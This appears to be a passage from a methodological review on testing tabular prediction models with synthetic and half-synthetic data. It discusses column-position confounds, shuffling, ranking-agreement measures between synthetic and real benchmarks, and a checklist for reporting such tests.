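Most testers can't repeat a released model's pretraining, but they can test the model with irrelevant features that the generator of its synthetic pretraining data is unlikely to have produced, such as shuffled columns from a real hospital table. If the model was pretrained on real tables, as TabDPT was, they also need to check that the original table was not in the pretraining data.

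### When position and relevance coincide

A simple design flaw can leave a synthetic test result with two explanations. In Hu and Ghelichi's tables, the informative features always came first, followed by any transformed copies and then the irrelevant features. As Hu and Ghelichi added irrelevant features, the two informative ones kept the top two places by attention, but they could have ranked highest because they were informative or because they came first.

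A network that gave the most attention to the first two columns, whatever they contained, would have produced the same ranking. Its predictions could also have been accurate, because those columns held all the information about the label. The tables with transformed copies have the same problem, because their features become less relevant from left to right. A network whose attention declined with position would also rank the copies above the irrelevant features.

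Shuffling the columns shows whether a network ranks features by relevance or by position. For each table, the tester reorders the columns at random, using the same order for every row, and records where each feature went. A network that ranks by relevance will still put the two informative features first and second, but one that ranks by position will do so only if the shuffle happens to put them in the first two columns. The chance of that is 1 in 28 with eight columns and 1 in 130,816 with 512. With 512 columns, ranking by position would change the informative features' average rank from 1.5 to about 256.5.

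A network's attention may also depend on both relevance and position, so the tester should place each kind of feature in several positions. Suppose an informative feature gets 30 percent of the attention in the first column and 24 percent in the last, while an irrelevant feature gets 9 and 5 percent in those positions. Relevance would then matter much more than position, but position would still have some effect. The tester can leave the model's own shuffling off during this experiment, because the recorded order shows which attention weight belongs to which feature.

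Column position probably explains little of Hu and Ghelichi's result. In one of their tables, an informative feature dropped out of the top two by SHAP importance while staying in the second column, which a fixed preference for early columns would not explain. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the columns of their real tables, and TabPFN v2 still responded very little to the irrelevant ones. Even so, shuffling Hu and Ghelichi's columns would have shown whether position mattered, with almost no extra work.

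### Do rankings carry over to real data?

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) says that a synthetic dataset should at least rank models in the same order as real data does. Such a dataset can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce each model's exact accuracy on real data.

*Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) turns this requirement into a score called synthetic ranking agreement, the share of model pairs that the synthetic and real data put in the same order. The paper uses 12 algorithms, which form 66 pairs. If 53 agreed, the score would be 0.80. Kendall's τ, a more common measure, subtracts the share of pairs in the opposite order from this score, which would give 0.61 here. For two unrelated rankings, agreement averages 0.5 and τ averages 0.

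In Zhao and colleagues' regression results, ranking the five models by how much R² they lost to irrelevant features gives the same order on the Friedman tasks as on real tables with shuffled columns added (τ = 1). Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly only once in 120 times. However, the four best models' losses on the real tables differed by at most 0.0015, so their order could easily change with other datasets. The match is evidence that this ranking carries over from synthetic features to real ones, but not that it holds for the irrelevant features that real tables already contain, because the irrelevant columns were artificial in both cases.

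A more realistic generator can bring model rankings on synthetic data much closer to those on real data. Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) found this in *GraphUniverse* for networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. They generated synthetic graphs to match the range of sizes and link patterns in each real dataset. Among models that use the links, the synthetic and real rankings correlated positively for every dataset. An older method, which generated one large graph from average values, gave negative correlations for half of the datasets.

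Van Langendonck and colleagues left two weak models out of that comparison because these models came last almost everywhere and inflated the correlations. The effect can be large. Suppose two datasets rank five models with a τ of 0, so five pairs are in the same order and five are in the opposite order. Adding two poor models that come sixth and seventh on both datasets creates 11 more agreeing pairs and raises τ to 0.52, although the synthetic data rank the original five no better than before.

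Synthetic data can also help choose a model's settings. *Synthics* (Vepsäläinen, 2026) generated regression datasets from formulas that resemble 100 known physics equations, and used them to choose among 20 settings for a tree-based model. On average, the chosen setting ranked 6th on real data, as good as tuning on real data. Settings chosen with random formulas ranked 10th, hardly better than the 10.5 expected from picking at random, and those chosen with pure noise ranked 19th. On pure noise, the best prediction is always the average, so tuning on it probably favoured settings that made the model's predictions almost constant.

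Real datasets disagree with each other, so a synthetic dataset can't be expected to agree perfectly with a real one. *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* (2022), a study of systems that recognise the same person in different camera images, therefore uses the agreement between pairs of real datasets as its standard. If real datasets typically agree with a τ of 0.6, a synthetic dataset that reaches 0.6 is about as good a guide as another real one.

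Benchmarks disagree partly because they use too few datasets. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text, treats its datasets as a sample from a larger population. Under this assumption, two benchmarks agree less with each other than either does with the ranking over the whole population, because both contain sampling error. Hog and colleagues found that the configurations that did best on a few real datasets did worse on a dataset not used to choose them. The gap shrank to the level of ordinary fitting error with eight datasets for log loss and 20 for ROC-AUC.

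### Known answers and half-synthetic tables

Defenders of synthetic data reply that only synthetic data supply a known answer. Kamalov and colleagues argue that testers must know the relevant features beforehand to judge a feature selection method exactly, and that synthetic data also let them vary one difficulty at a time. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) recommends including simulations in any comprehensive comparison of feature ranking methods. *Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers* (2021) accepts the advantage of a known answer but adds that it may be impossible to know whether the simulated patterns match real ones.

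The case for synthetic datasets is convincing for testing which features a model relies on. If a prediction changes with a column of an unaltered real table, the change may be correct, because the column may be relevant to the label. The case is weaker for testing accuracy, because researchers can measure that directly with real labels.

Half-synthetic tables have some of the advantages of both real and synthetic data. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) added columns of uniform noise to four real tables, bringing them to as many as 2,000 columns. It also added 1,000 shuffled gene measurements to a real gene dataset to measure how many of them a selection method would wrongly pick.

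Using shuffled copies of real columns instead of fully synthetic data brings tests for irrelevant features much closer to real conditions. Shuffled copies help less with redundant features, because the roles of the original columns remain unknown. They don't help with unstable features, because a shuffled column is irrelevant in both the training and test rows.

A tester can also do the reverse, keeping the real columns and computing a new label from a few of them. Every other column is then redundant or irrelevant, because the chosen columns determine the label. The table keeps its real skew and correlations, and the tester knows which features are informative, but the rule that produces the label is invented. Using both kinds of table would test more than using either alone. Testing for unstable features still requires data from different times or places, or an artificial change like the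 one in Bouadi and colleagues' recipe.

### What a report of such a test should state

- how the tester generated the columns and labels, including the random seeds, the role of each column and any relationships among the irrelevant ones;
- the model's accuracy and ROC-AUC on the unaltered table, next to those of a constant classifier;
- how much the predictions changed when irrelevant features changed, and how much when informative features changed;
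- how many column orders the tester tried, and whether the model also shuffled the columns itself;
- the number of seeds and tables, and the tolerance the tester chose before seeing the results;
- which kinds of irrelevant features the model met in pretraining, or that this is unknown;
- the results on real or half-synthetic tables, with the number of datasets and the models behind any ranking correlation;
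- which differences between the training data and later data the test did not cover.
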